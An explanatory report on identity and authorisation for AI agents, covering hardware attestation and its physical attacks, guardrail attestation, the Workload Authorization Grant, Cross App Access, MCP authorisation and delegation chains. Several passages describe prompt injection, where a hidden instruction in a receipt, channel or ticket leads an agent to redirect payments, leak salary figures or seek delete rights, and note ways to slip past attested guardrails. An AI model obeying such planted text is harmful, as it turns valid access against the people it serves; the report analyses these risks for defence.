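With that key, the researchers could sign a false report that any software was running under protection. They also ran work on graphics processors without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation for confidential computing by presenting an attestation from a different computer. They extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

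The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company's protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no mitigation. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against.

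How much the report proves depends on who has the machine. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers designed their server products for data centres whose operators provide physical security, whereas many customers bought them to avoid having to trust the operator. If Ana's employer rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company, the report is still good evidence against remote intruders and other customers. If a stranger offers the same report from a computer at home, it proves little. Some services now also check that the hardware is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors. Both measures help, but they again require some of the trust in an operator that these customers wanted to avoid.

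### What a measurement of an agent covers

Even with a genuine report, a service learns only about the things that somebody measured. For the expense agent these would be:

| Question | Possible evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine is it on? | The TPM challenge | What software the machine is running |
| What did the machine start? | Startup measurements from a TPM or a confidential virtual machine | What changed afterwards |
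| Which program is it? | A hash of the program or container image | Whether the program has flaws |
| Which model does it use? | A hash of the weights, if they are on the measured machine | Which model answers, if it is behind a remote API |
| What has it read? | None from a startup measurement | Whether a receipt contained hidden instructions |
| What will it do next? | None | Whether its next action is one Ana would want |

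Remote models leave a large gap in hardware proof, since many agents use them. A measurement of the expense agent's program can show which address it contacts and which model it requests. The program can also check the certificate at that address, so that an impostor cannot answer in the provider's place. Neither check reveals which weights the provider ran. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model. Otsuka and colleagues mention SVIP, an attempt to fill this gap by establishing that a particular model produced a particular output.

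Running the model locally would not protect the agent from malicious instructions in what it reads. Suppose a confidential virtual machine contains the expense agent and its weights, and every hash is correct. An employee uploads a receipt with a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and the model follows it. The program and weights have not changed, so a new attestation report would show the same hashes as one from before the upload. The payment service would receive the fraudulent request from an approved machine, program and model.

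### Attesting guardrails, prompts and actions

Several groups are trying to extend attestation beyond the machine and the program. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest the software that checks an agent's behaviour. A user of someone else's agent cannot see whether it runs the safety filter its developer advertises, and the developer may not want to publish the agent. In this system, a public program containing the filter, or guardrail, starts inside an isolated environment, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the hardware does not measure, and the public program handles all the agent's input and output. With each response, the user can receive a signed document containing the hash of the public program and a hash covering the request and the response.

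The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 through a remote API and an isolated environment from Amazon Web Services. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change. Running inside the isolated environment made the guardrail and the responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, against $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

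The proof establishes that the guardrail ran, but not that it made the right decision. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the team's sample, and a response that it wrongly passed would still come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find inputs that get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and no executable code. They warn developers against advertising the system as proof of safety.

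*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers the agent's own configuration. Just before the agent calls its model, a monitor checks that the model is the approved one, that each tool comes from the expected code, and that a hash of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) matches the approved version. It blocks the agent if anything differs. This would catch an intruder who had rewritten the expense agent's system prompt, but not a malicious receipt, which leaves the prompt unchanged. So far the design exists only as a simulation. The checks run in the same process as the rest of the system, produce no signed report and do not measure the host. If the request goes on to an agent in another organisation, nobody repeats the checks there.

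*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests the behaviour of agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS derives limits from the authorised job and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster, which could matter if several agents together did something that none was allowed to do alone. An equivalent for the expense agent might flag a payment to an account that does not belong to the employee who filed the claim, even if the machine, program and prompt were all in order. Somebody would first have to turn "process the expense claims" into limits that a program can check. Kasselman and colleagues leave the corresponding step of deriving an agent's permissions from its task outside the scope of their draft.

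## Agents with their own credentials under the Workload Authorization Grant

SPIRE suits a company that runs agents on its own machines. Many companies instead use a hosted platform, which may create one agent for each chat channel, code repository or build pipeline and delete it when the work is done. These agents need to reach ticket trackers, log services and other systems outside the platform. The proposed Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) would let each agent do so under its own name. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, published the first version in August 2026. The November revision has four co-authors, from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity.

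### One credential for every agent

An administrator could register each agent at each service. For 50 agents and 10 services, that would mean 500 registrations, and somebody would have to update them whenever the platform created or deleted an agent. The August version gives a second reason companies don't do this: the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. So all of a company's agents on the platform share one credential.

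Glean, which sells AI search and agents to companies, documents an arrangement of this kind. In its instructions, an administrator creates a single service account (an account for programs, not tied to any employee) at the monitoring company Datadog and uses it for a shared MCP connection. Datadog records the tool, its arguments, the user's identity and the MCP client for every call. If two agents share the account and client, an administrator cannot tell from these records which agent made a call.

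Anthropic's announcement of support for WAG lists two further problems. Agents often get more access than they need, because a shared credential has to cover all of their needs. And to cut off one agent, the company must replace the key for every other agent too. Shared keys can also leak. WorkOS, an identity company, cites the security firm GitGuardian, which counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which still worked.

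### Registration, identifier and grant

Carleton and colleagues propose that a service trust the platform once and then accept whichever agents the platform vouches for. If a company called Acme wants its agents to use a ticket tracker, the steps are:

1. An administrator registers the platform's workload identity provider, the component that signs statements about agents, at the tracker's authorisation server. The registration records the provider's name (its issuer identifier) and how to get its public keys. The administrator also sets a policy for what its agents may do. Nobody exchanges a secret or any details of individual agents.
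2. When someone at Acme creates an agent, the platform assigns it a permanent identifier. The platform sends nothing to the tracker.
3. When the agent needs the tracker, it gets a grant from the identity provider. The grant is a signed JSON Web Token that names this one agent. The agent sends it to the authorisation server and normally specifies which service it wants to use.
4. The server looks up the registration and checks the signature with the keys it has on record. It must ignore any key that comes with the grant itself. It may not turn an agent away just because it has never seen that agent before.
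5. The server applies its own policy and issues an access token. It must not issue a refresh token, so the agent has to come back with a new grant.

The grant involves no browser or consent screen, and the agent needs no client secret. It uses an existing OAuth format, which keeps the changes small. According to the August version, a service only has to change the part of its authorisation server that issues tokens, and everything behind that server can keep accepting the same access tokens.

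The platform must never reassign one agent's identifier to another. If it did, a new agent could inherit permissions that the tracker had attached to a deleted one, and its actions would appear in the old agent's history. The server must also store each identifier with the provider that issued it, as with users' identifiers in federation.

### The example token

Carleton and colleagues give an example of a grant for the ticket tracker. A short header marks it as a WAG and names the signing algorithm and the key. The body has nine fields:

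| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Acme's address at the platform | Names the identity provider that signed the grant |
| sub | agent/7f3d9as3 | The agent's permanent identifier |
| nickname | Database Migration helper | A label for people, which no server may use to decide access |
| roles | databases-team | An optional statement by the platform about the agent |
| aud | The tracker's authorisation server | The server that should accept the grant |
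| iat | 1785271680 | Time of issue, 20:48:00 UTC on 28 July 2026 |
| exp | 1785271980 | Time of expiry, 20:53:00 UTC the same day |
| jti | A long random string | A unique number for this grant |
| scope | tickets:read comments:write | The permissions requested, of which the server may grant only some |

The subject of Ana's calendar token was Ana. Here it is the agent, and no field names a person.

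The two times are 300 seconds apart, so the agent has five minutes to exchange the grant. The server sets the access token's lifetime separately, and Carleton and colleagues advise against letting it outlast the grant by much. If both last five minutes, the agent's access would end within ten minutes after the platform stops signing grants for it, because the agent could exchange its last grant just before it expires and then use the access token for another five minutes. The five-minute figure comes from the example, and the draft recommends short lifetimes without setting a maximum.

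### Two agents with one role

The same example continues with two agents. An administrator has set up the platform so that members of the databases team can create agents with the role "databases-team". In the ticket tracker, this role lets an agent read and comment on tickets in the team's projects, which is less than the team's members can do. In the log service, it gives an agent the same access as the team.

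One member of the team creates the Database Migration helper, and another creates an agent nicknamed "Latency optimizer". Each agent gets an access token when it first contacts either service, without further work by an administrator. Their grants have the same role but different identifiers.

If the Latency optimizer starts posting nonsense on tickets, Acme can now find out which agent is responsible, provided the tracker logs the identifier. The August version only outlines what services should log, and the November version has no section on logging. Once Acme has identified the agent, it can have the platform stop signing for that agent, which ends its access everywhere, or the tracker can block its identifier. The Database Migration helper keeps working in either case.

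The two agents still have identical permissions at each service. The Latency optimizer can comment on tickets even if it only needs logs. Acme could fix this with a second role, or the platform could request a narrower scope for one agent. Whether Anthropic's statement that each agent can be "given only the access required" holds therefore depends on how finely a company divides its roles.

### Adoption and status

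Anthropic announced on 8 December 2026 that two of its products support WAG in beta: Claude Tag, an assistant that works in a team's Slack channels, and Claude Managed Agents, which hosts agents that developers build. The beta is public for Claude Tag and private for Managed Agents, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*. Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept the grants in their MCP servers. Datadog also runs its own agents on Managed Agents, and they use WAG to sign in to its MCP server. The US pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health uses WAG to connect agents to internal MCP servers.

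An identity provider can sit between agents and an MCP server, so the server has to trust only the customer's own provider instead of each agent platform. Among identity companies, Defakto supports WAG and Okta is building support. This list of adopters comes from Anthropic, which gave no usage figures. Two of the co-authors work for OpenAI and Ping Identity, but Pogorelec names neither company as an adopter.

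WAG is an individual Internet-Draft that no IETF working group has adopted, so Anthropic overstates its status by calling it an open standard. As Flanagan points out, even discussion in a working group does not make a proposal a standard. The draft expires on 6 May 2027 unless its editors renew it. They describe the November text as early and exploratory, say that it does not represent a shipped design, and have not decided whether the mechanism should have its own document. Anthropic announced its beta five weeks after that text. A company that adopts WAG now should expect details to change, although the underlying OAuth format is established.

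### How Claude Tag does it

The differences between Claude Tag's tokens and the draft's example affect what a service can control. The September version of Anthropic's *Identity token reference* describes a token that lasts ten minutes and names the customer's organisation and one agent. Each agent belongs to a single Slack channel. The token has no fields for roles, scope or the person who made the request. Software outside the agent's sandbox handles the token, so the language model never sees it.

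Without roles, a service has to decide access from the agent's identifier or its organisation. Anthropic recommends that the service accept only agents whose exact identifiers are on a list. Somebody then has to add each new agent to the list, which is the work that Carleton and colleagues wanted to remove. The administrator's console doesn't display the identifiers, so a service has to learn them from the tokens it receives or from a cloud provider's logs. It is easier to accept every agent in the organisation, including those in channels that don't exist yet. Administrators can still choose which channels may use a connection, but the platform, not the service, enforces that limit.

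A single issuer also signs the tokens of all Claude Tag customers. In August Carleton required a separate issuer for each customer, because with a shared one every authorisation server has to tell the customers apart itself. The November version only recommends separate issuers. With a shared issuer, a token from an unrelated company can have a valid signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, and only the organisation's identifier shows that it belongs to someone else. Anthropic makes administrators tick a box to confirm that their authorisation server checks this identifier, but the console doesn't test this. A server that skips the check could issue tokens for Acme's data to another company's agent.

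Anthropic tells customers to cut off access by removing the connection in the console. If the connection is to an authorisation server, Claude stops using it within about a minute, but any access token the server has already issued stays valid until it expires. Claude Tag will reuse access tokens that last up to a day, so a service that issues such long tokens loses much of the benefit of a ten-minute grant.

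### Relying on the platform's word

Because a service accepts agents it has never seen, the platform's signing key is far more valuable than any one agent's credential. A thief with the key could sign grants for real or invented agents and give them any role. Every authorisation server that trusts the issuer would accept these grants. Each token stolen from Drift gave access to one customer's account, but a shared issuer's key could give access to many customers' systems. Binding access tokens to keys with DPoP would not prevent this, since the thief could request tokens bound to a new key. Carleton and colleagues warn that anyone who controls the issuer's domain name has similar power, because servers may fetch the public keys from that domain.

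To recover, the platform would replace the key. Servers that fetch keys from a published address could pick up the new one automatically, but where an administrator had entered the key manually, someone would have to update it by hand. The logs would also be unreliable, because forged grants could carry the identifiers of real agents. If the platform kept its own record of the grants it signed, investigators could identify the forgeries by comparing the grants' unique numbers with that record.

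A wrong role is harder to notice, because the grant is genuine. Suppose somebody mistakenly gives "databases-team" to an agent that Acme's marketing staff use. The log service would show the agent everything the databases team can see, while the tracker's narrower policy would limit it to reading and commenting. Neither service would have any sign of a mistake. Roles can also become outdated. If the employee who created the Database Migration helper changes teams, someone has to decide who is responsible for it. Carleton and colleagues list agent ownership as an open issue.

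*AI Agent Access Control*, by the identity software vendor Curity, makes the related objection that Claude Tag puts too many access decisions in the AI workspace and too few in a company's own identity provider and policies. Using Defakto or Okta as an intermediary could answer part of this objection, because an MCP server would then rely on the company's identity provider. That provider would still need to identify the agent.

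WAG does not specify how the agent gets its grant. The platform has to know which running program is agent 7f3d9as3 before it signs anything. It could use attestation of the kind SPIRE performs, but the August version put attestation of running agents out of scope. If the platform confuses two agents, the service logs the wrong one even though the signature is valid. A shared key could also remain in use at this stage. In June, before Managed Agents supported WAG, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use the credentials stored there when starting a session. If grants work the same way, a service can identify the agent but cannot tell which holder of the API key started it.

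The grant is also a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. A server can limit the theft by accepting each grant only once, but Carleton and colleagues have not decided whether to require this, or whether to require proof that the sender holds a key. Their security considerations include several other risks:

- The number of agents can grow without any action by the service, and each one leaves a record at the authorisation server. The server can cap new agents from each platform.
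- If several organisations share an authorisation server, the wrong one might register a platform and have another organisation's agents routed to it.
- A nickname can imitate another agent or a person, for instance with letters that look alike.
- Error messages can reveal to anyone who sends a grant which platforms a server trusts.

Carleton and colleagues leave access on behalf of a user to other specifications. A service can therefore trace a comment to the Latency optimizer but not to the employee who told it to write it. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* describes an employee who gets access through a channel although nobody has checked her own permissions, so inviting someone to the channel effectively grants them access. Oasis sells tools for managing such identities, but its description matches Anthropic's documentation, in which the token contains nothing about the person. According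 to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, administrators can limit who may use Claude Tag or disable it in particular channels. In direct messages, Claude instead uses the individual's own account and credentials, and the result carries that person's name.

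## Agents acting for employees across company applications

A Workload Authorization Grant names an agent but no employee, so it doesn't work when the agent needs one person's data. If Ana asks an assistant to summarise last week's messages in her project channels, the request to the chat application has to identify her so that the application returns only her messages. Ordinary OAuth can do this, but Ana would have to authorise the assistant separately at each application. Her employer's identity provider would have no record of these connections, even though it handles her sign-in to both the assistant and the applications.

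*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) instead routes such connections through the identity provider. It is a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, so it is further along in the standards process than the Workload Authorization Grant. Okta (2025) announced the method as Cross App Access and presented it as a way for IT teams to decide which applications connect and what agents can reach.

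### From sign-in to access token

Suppose Ana's assistant and the chat application come from different vendors, and both accept sign-ins from her employer's identity provider. Her request then goes as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement about her sign-in that names the assistant as its audience.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider, authenticates itself and asks for access to the chat application with the scopes "chat.read" and "chat.history".
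3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this same assistant. It then applies the policy that the employer's administrator has set, which may allow all of the request, part of it or none.
4. If the policy allows access, the identity provider signs a new assertion for the chat application's authorisation server. Parecki and colleagues call this assertion an ID-JAG, after the initials of the draft's title.
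5. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to that server and authenticates with the credentials it uses there. The server checks the signature, audience and expiry, and also that the client named in the ID-JAG is the one that has just authenticated.
6. The server finds Ana's account, applies its own policy and issues an access token. It can still grant less than the ID-JAG allows, or refuse.

The chat application could not safely accept the ID token itself, because every application Ana signs in to receives one and could use it to read her messages.

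The ID-JAG names Ana as the subject and the assistant as the client, so the chat application can identify both the assistant making the request and the person it is acting for. To use a stolen copy, a thief also needs the assistant's credentials at the chat application. The identity provider can also use DPoP to bind the ID-JAG to a key, but this is optional. Parecki and colleagues advise that the assistant check the ID-JAG for the key, because an identity provider might silently ignore the request to bind it.

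### The administrator's decision and the missing consent screen

In this exchange, the administrator decides whether the assistant may act for Ana in the chat application. The chat application no longer shows Ana a consent screen. She signs in once, and the assistant can then obtain tokens for every application the policy allows.

The Model Context Protocol blog describes repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest problems in connecting agents at work. Without central control, each employee has to connect every service by hand, security staff have no common record of the connections, and an employee can attach a personal account to a work tool by mistake. An engineer at one customer, quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, says that 2,000 employees now get their connections through Okta when they first log in.

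But the consent screen also showed Ana which program was requesting access, and to what, and it let her refuse. The draft has no replacement for it. An employer can explain the connections another way, but an employee who never looks at the assistant's settings may not know that it can read her chat history.

The ID-JAG can record when Ana signed in and whether she used a hardware key, but these details are not evidence about the summary she requested. If the policy requires a more recent or stronger sign-in, the identity provider can refuse the exchange until she signs in again. Ana confirms her identity when she does so, but she does not approve a particular action.

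Central control makes it easier to withdraw an employee's access, though the withdrawal may not take full effect immediately. The identity provider can stop issuing ID-JAGs at once, but existing access tokens keep working until they expire, as with the Workload Authorization Grant. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* nevertheless states that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients.

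In Parecki and colleagues' AI agent example, the ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds and the access token lasts 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours. If the assistant gets an ID-JAG at 08:59 and the administrator removes Ana's access at 09:00, the assistant could still exchange the ID-JAG just before 09:04 and use the new access token until almost 09:04 the next day. The chat application can prevent this by issuing shorter tokens or by checking the state of Ana's account at every request. These lifetimes are only examples, but a company that expects immediate revocation needs to check what each application does.

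### MCP authorisation and its enterprise extension

Many agents reach applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which the agent's software contains a client and each tool or data source sits behind a server. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the revision of 28 July, assigns OAuth roles to the client and server. The MCP server accepts access tokens, and a separate authorisation server, which the same company may run, issues them.

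An MCP client needs very little information in advance. If Ana's assistant connects to a project tracker for the first time, it proceeds like this:

1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The tracker refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself, and usually with the scopes that the request needs.
2. The document names the tracker's authorisation server. The assistant looks up that server's addresses and features.
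3. The assistant identifies itself. It may already have a registration, or it can use a web address as its client identifier, and the authorisation server then fetches a description of the assistant from that address. An older method, in which the client registers itself on the spot, still exists, but the July revision deprecates it.
4. The assistant opens Ana's browser at the authorisation server, names the tracker as the service it wants to use and sends a hash of a fresh secret.
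5. Ana signs in and consents. Her browser returns an authorisation code, and the assistant checks that any issuer named in the reply is the server it meant to use.
6. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the secret, which proves that it started the process.

The tracker must verify that the authorisation server issued each token specifically for the tracker. If a later request needs more permission, the tracker can refuse it and list the missing scopes, and the assistant can ask for a new token. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a client request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so it doesn't lose access it still needs. An assistant that follows this advice collects permissions as it works. If it starts a long task by reading tickets and later has to edit one, it holds both permissions for the rest of the task.

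Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these steps apply only to servers reached over the web. A local MCP server, which the client starts as a program on the same machine, should take its credentials from its environment. An assistant may therefore follow these steps for the tracker but use an API key stored in a settings file for a local database tool.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an MCP extension that replaces the fourth and fifth steps with an ID-JAG. The assistant exchanges Ana's existing ID token for an ID-JAG at her employer's identity provider, then exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at the tracker's authorisation server. It must not send her to the tracker's consent screen. Okta is the first identity provider to support the extension, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and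 Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase support it on their servers. The blog calls the extension stable, but the IETF draft it relies on is unfinished. The version of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November and still contains a note that one step might be redesigned.

### The confused deputy problem

An MCP server often connects an agent to another company's service. This creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted intermediary into using its authority for the wrong party.

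Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident at the computer company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The system had correctly identified the compiler and checked its permission, but it had no way to determine whose authority the compiler should have been using.

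The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a modern version. Suppose an MCP server connects many assistants to one calendar company and uses the same client identifier for all of them. Ana connects her assistant, and the calendar company stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent to the MCP server. An attacker then registers their own program with the MCP server and gets Ana to follow a link that starts a connection. The calendar company recognises the MCP server and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen, even though Ana never approved the attacker's program. The MCP server completes the connection, and the attacker gains access to Ana's calendar.

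To prevent this, the MCP server must ask Ana about each new client before it contacts the calendar company. Its own consent page must name the client and show the permissions and the address that will receive the result. The server must also accept only the exact return address that the client registered.

A related mistake is to pass tokens through, as when the tracker's MCP server needs data from a log service and forwards the token that the assistant sent. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this, and requires the MCP server to obtain a separate token from the log service's authorisation server. If the log service accepted tokens issued for the tracker, somebody who stole one from the tracker could use it at the log service. The log service might also record the tracker's request as coming from the assistant, and the developers of each service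 might rely on the other service to do the checks.

These rules protect the connections between programs, but the agent is also Ana's deputy, and prompt injection can make it misuse its valid tokens to harm her. A hidden instruction in one of her channels might lead the assistant to copy salary figures into a public ticket. Enterprise-Managed Authorization may increase this risk, because it can connect an assistant to many applications at the first login, including some that Ana would never have connected herself. An administrator can reduce the risk by enabling fewer applications or granting read-only access.

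### Token exchange and the actor field

A service that is not allowed to forward a user's token needs a way to get a new one for the same user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF standard RFC 8693 by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), defines a general request for this. The service sends an authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person whose authority it needs to use. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. The server returns a new token for the next service. Exchanging Ana's ID token for an ID-JAG is one use of this standard, and Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow does a similar job within Microsoft's identity system.

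The new token can name the actor in an "act" field, as South recommends, so the next service can determine that the assistant is working for Ana. When the assistant passes work to another agent, the server can name the new agent in the field and nest the assistant's entry inside the new agent's, so the token contains the whole chain.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant for a project report, and the assistant starts a second agent, the summariser, to read the tickets. Ana may read, edit and delete tickets in the tracker. The assistant needs to edit some of them, but the summariser only has to read them for a few minutes. The tokens ought to look like this:

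| Party | Subject | Actor | Permissions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in her own session | Ana | None | Read, edit, delete | End of her session |
| Assistant | Ana | Assistant | Read, edit | 15:00 |
| Summariser | Ana | Summariser, with the assistant nested inside | Read | 14:15 |

Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation". The summariser should have no permissions that the assistant lacks, and the assistant should have none that Ana lacks. No token should stay valid longer than the one it came from. An agent could then never gain permissions by asking another agent to act for it.

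RFC 8693 allows such a chain but leaves enforcement of the rule to the authorisation server's policy. Suppose the summariser reads a malicious ticket and requests permission to delete. Ana has that permission, so a server that checks only her rights could grant the request, even though the assistant never had the permission. A server that also compared the request with the assistant's token would refuse it.

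The nested actors do not help the tracker catch the error, because the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The tracker can log that the assistant started the summariser, but it may not use that fact to refuse the deletion.

Revocation has a similar gap, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token's later validity to the old token. If an administrator revokes the assistant's token at 14:05, the summariser's token may keep working until 14:15 unless the authorisation server has its own way to link the two. The token also has no standard field for the purpose of the job, so the summariser can read every ticket that Ana can, including those unrelated to the report.

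Parecki and colleagues specify less of the chain. Their draft lets a client include an actor token when it requests an ID-JAG, but does not specify how the identity provider should check that token or whether the ID-JAG must name the actor. They warn that a client could combine Ana's genuine token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain an ID-JAG that overstates what the agent may do. They also warn against treating the client as the actor, because one client application may run many agents.

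The summariser cannot use the ID token that the assistant holds for Ana, because the identity provider checks that an ID token belongs to the client that presents it. The assistant could request access on the summariser's behalf, but then the tracker might identify only the assistant. Alternatively, the summariser could be a separate client that Ana signs in to. The identity provider would then apply the administrator's policy for the summariser to Ana's new sign-in. The draft includes no way to inform the identity provider that the assistant was supposed to pass on only permission to read.

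To use a second application, the summariser needs a new ID-JAG, because each one is valid for a single authorisation server. This limits where a stolen or misused ID-JAG works, but it makes the permissions harder to compare. Different companies define "read" in the tracker and "read" in the log service, and an identity provider cannot tell from the names whether one permission is narrower than the other. *OpenID Connect for Agents*, the 2025 proposal that forbids any party to pass on more permission than it holds, has the same problem whenever a chain crosses between services.

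### Narrowing and revoking delegated authority

Computer scientists worked on these problems long before AI agents, and some of their solutions would close particular gaps in the chain.

Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The tracker would compute a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) from a secret key K and an identifier for the token. HMAC mixes a key with a message and cannot feasibly be reversed. To add the restriction "read only", the assistant computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only") and gives the summariser the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The summariser can add another restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove "read only" because it would need s₀ to compute a valid signature without that restriction. The tracker knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and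 check every restriction.

This would stop the summariser from obtaining permission to delete through its macaroon, but nothing would force the assistant to narrow its own macaroon before handing it over. The tracker also has to understand each restriction, and only a service with K can check the signature. Biscuit, a later open-source format, uses public-key signatures, which a service can check without a secret key. Revoking the original identifier disables every macaroon derived from it. One way to cut off only the summariser is to add a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service, for instance that the summariser's job is still running.

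Another approach keeps a central record of who granted what access to whom, which forms a delegation graph. In 1976 Griffiths and Wade designed one for System R, IBM's experimental database. Each grant was a timestamped link from one user to another. When someone revoked a grant, the database also removed the later grants that depended on it, but kept those with independent support. In the example, revoking the assistant's access at 14:05 would cut off the summariser at once, unless Ana had also authorised the summariser directly. Modern databases offer similar cascading revocation. Cascading revocation works because a single system records every grant, and no such system exists for agents that move between the products of several companies.

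Relational authorisation stores permissions as relationships, such as "Ana is an editor of this project", and uses them to decide each access request. Google's Zanzibar, which does this for services including Drive and Calendar, is the best evidence that frequent checks are practical at scale. Google reported in 2019 that Zanzibar held trillions of access rules and handled millions of requests per second. It answered 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Checks must also respect the order of changes. If Ana removes someone from a folder and then adds a confidential file, a check against slightly old data could let that person open the new file. To prevent this, Zanzibar lets an application require a check to use permission data at least as recent as the file.

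A tracker with such a system could store "the summariser may read tickets in this project for Ana until 14:15" and delete the entry when the job ends. The agent's token would then be useless even if nobody had revoked it. However, Google's figures measure speed and reliability for ordinary documents and accounts. They do not show that a company can translate an agent's task into the right relationships. If the tracker allowed the summariser to read the whole project when it needed only three tickets, Zanzibar would permit the unnecessary access.

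### Where both applications trust one identity provider

Cross App Access requires the assistant to accept sign-ins from the employer's identity provider, and the chat application must independently trust the same provider to identify its users. The provider must also have a record of the name under which the assistant is registered at the chat application. Many companies that run hundreds of applications behind one sign-in system already have much of this in place, and one administrator has the authority to set the policy.

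The extension still takes work by three vendors. The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption says it is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation server work together. An application can trust several identity providers, but somebody has to configure each one and decide which accounts it may issue assertions for.

On the open web, there is often no shared provider with the right authority. When Ana books a private holiday, the airline has no reason to let her employer decide what her assistant may do, and Ana may not want that either. Parecki and colleagues describe uses outside companies, such as an email program that uses Ana's sign-in at her mail provider to reach a separate calendar service. The calendar service would still have to trust the mail provider, and the provider's policy would replace Ana's consent. A few large consumer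 sign-in companies could fill this role for many services, but they would then decide which agents could connect.

The draft therefore lets an agent request an ID-JAG first and use ordinary OAuth authorisation if it cannot get one. For the flight to Lisbon, Ana's assistant would send her to the airline's own consent screen.

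## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and the limits of one vendor's framework

Cross App Access needs an identity provider that both applications trust, and in many companies that provider is Microsoft Entra ID. Entra keeps an organisation's accounts in a directory called a tenant. Until recently, these accounts were mainly for people, devices and ordinary programs. Microsoft has now added Entra Agent ID, a set of features that gives agents their own accounts in the same tenant. A company can use it to see which agents it has registered, who is responsible for each one and what each may access. Most of this information stays inside the tenant, even when an agent uses other companies' systems.

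### Blueprints, identities and user accounts

Microsoft defines four kinds of object for agents:

- An agent identity blueprint is the template for one type of agent. It holds the credential and settings that all agents of that type share.
- A blueprint principal represents a blueprint in a particular tenant. A software vendor can create one blueprint, and each customer's tenant then has its own principal for it.
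- An agent identity is the account of a single agent, with a unique ID and a display name.
- An agent's user account is an optional addition for services that accept only users, such as Exchange mailboxes and Teams. Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID* explains that each one belongs to exactly one agent identity and has no password.

According to Microsoft, agent identities have no credentials of their own and rely on their blueprint to get tokens. Fifty agents that share a blueprint therefore don't need fifty secrets, but anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can request tokens for all fifty.

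### One agent from creation to removal

Suppose Ana's employer builds its expense agent on Microsoft's cloud. Priya develops the software, and Ben in finance is responsible for how the company uses it.

1. Priya creates a blueprint. A setting in the tenant determines whether any employee may do this or only people with an agent developer or administrator role. She gives the blueprint a certificate and names Ben as its sponsor.
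2. She uses the blueprint to create an agent identity called "Expense agent". Priya is its owner, which means that she looks after its setup and credentials. Ben is its sponsor. He answers for its purpose, reviews its access and decides whether the company should keep it, but he has no technical control over it.
3. At night the agent checks the claims database on its own authority. Its software authenticates to Entra with the blueprint's certificate and specifies the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for an access token to the database. The access token identifies the expense agent and no employee.
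4. When Ana asks about a claim, the agent acts for her. The expense application passes on the token from her sign-in, and the agent's software sends it to Entra along with the intermediate token. Entra then issues an access token that names Ana as the user and the expense agent as the client. Ana or an administrator must already have consented to this access.
5. The agent also has a mailbox for receipts, so Priya gives it a user account. One more exchange at Entra produces a token for that account.
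6. Two years later the company replaces the agent. Ben disables it, and Priya deletes it once nobody has complained.

Entra applies the company's Conditional Access policies before it issues an access token to an agent, but it does not examine each payment or message that follows. Microsoft extended these policies to agents in November 2025, while Agent ID was still in preview. An administrator could apply a policy to all agents, to selected ones or to every agent from one blueprint, and could use it to block agents that Microsoft's risk detection had flagged. Conditional Access can also require a second login factor from an employee, but an agent cannot provide one, so the preview offered only blocking.

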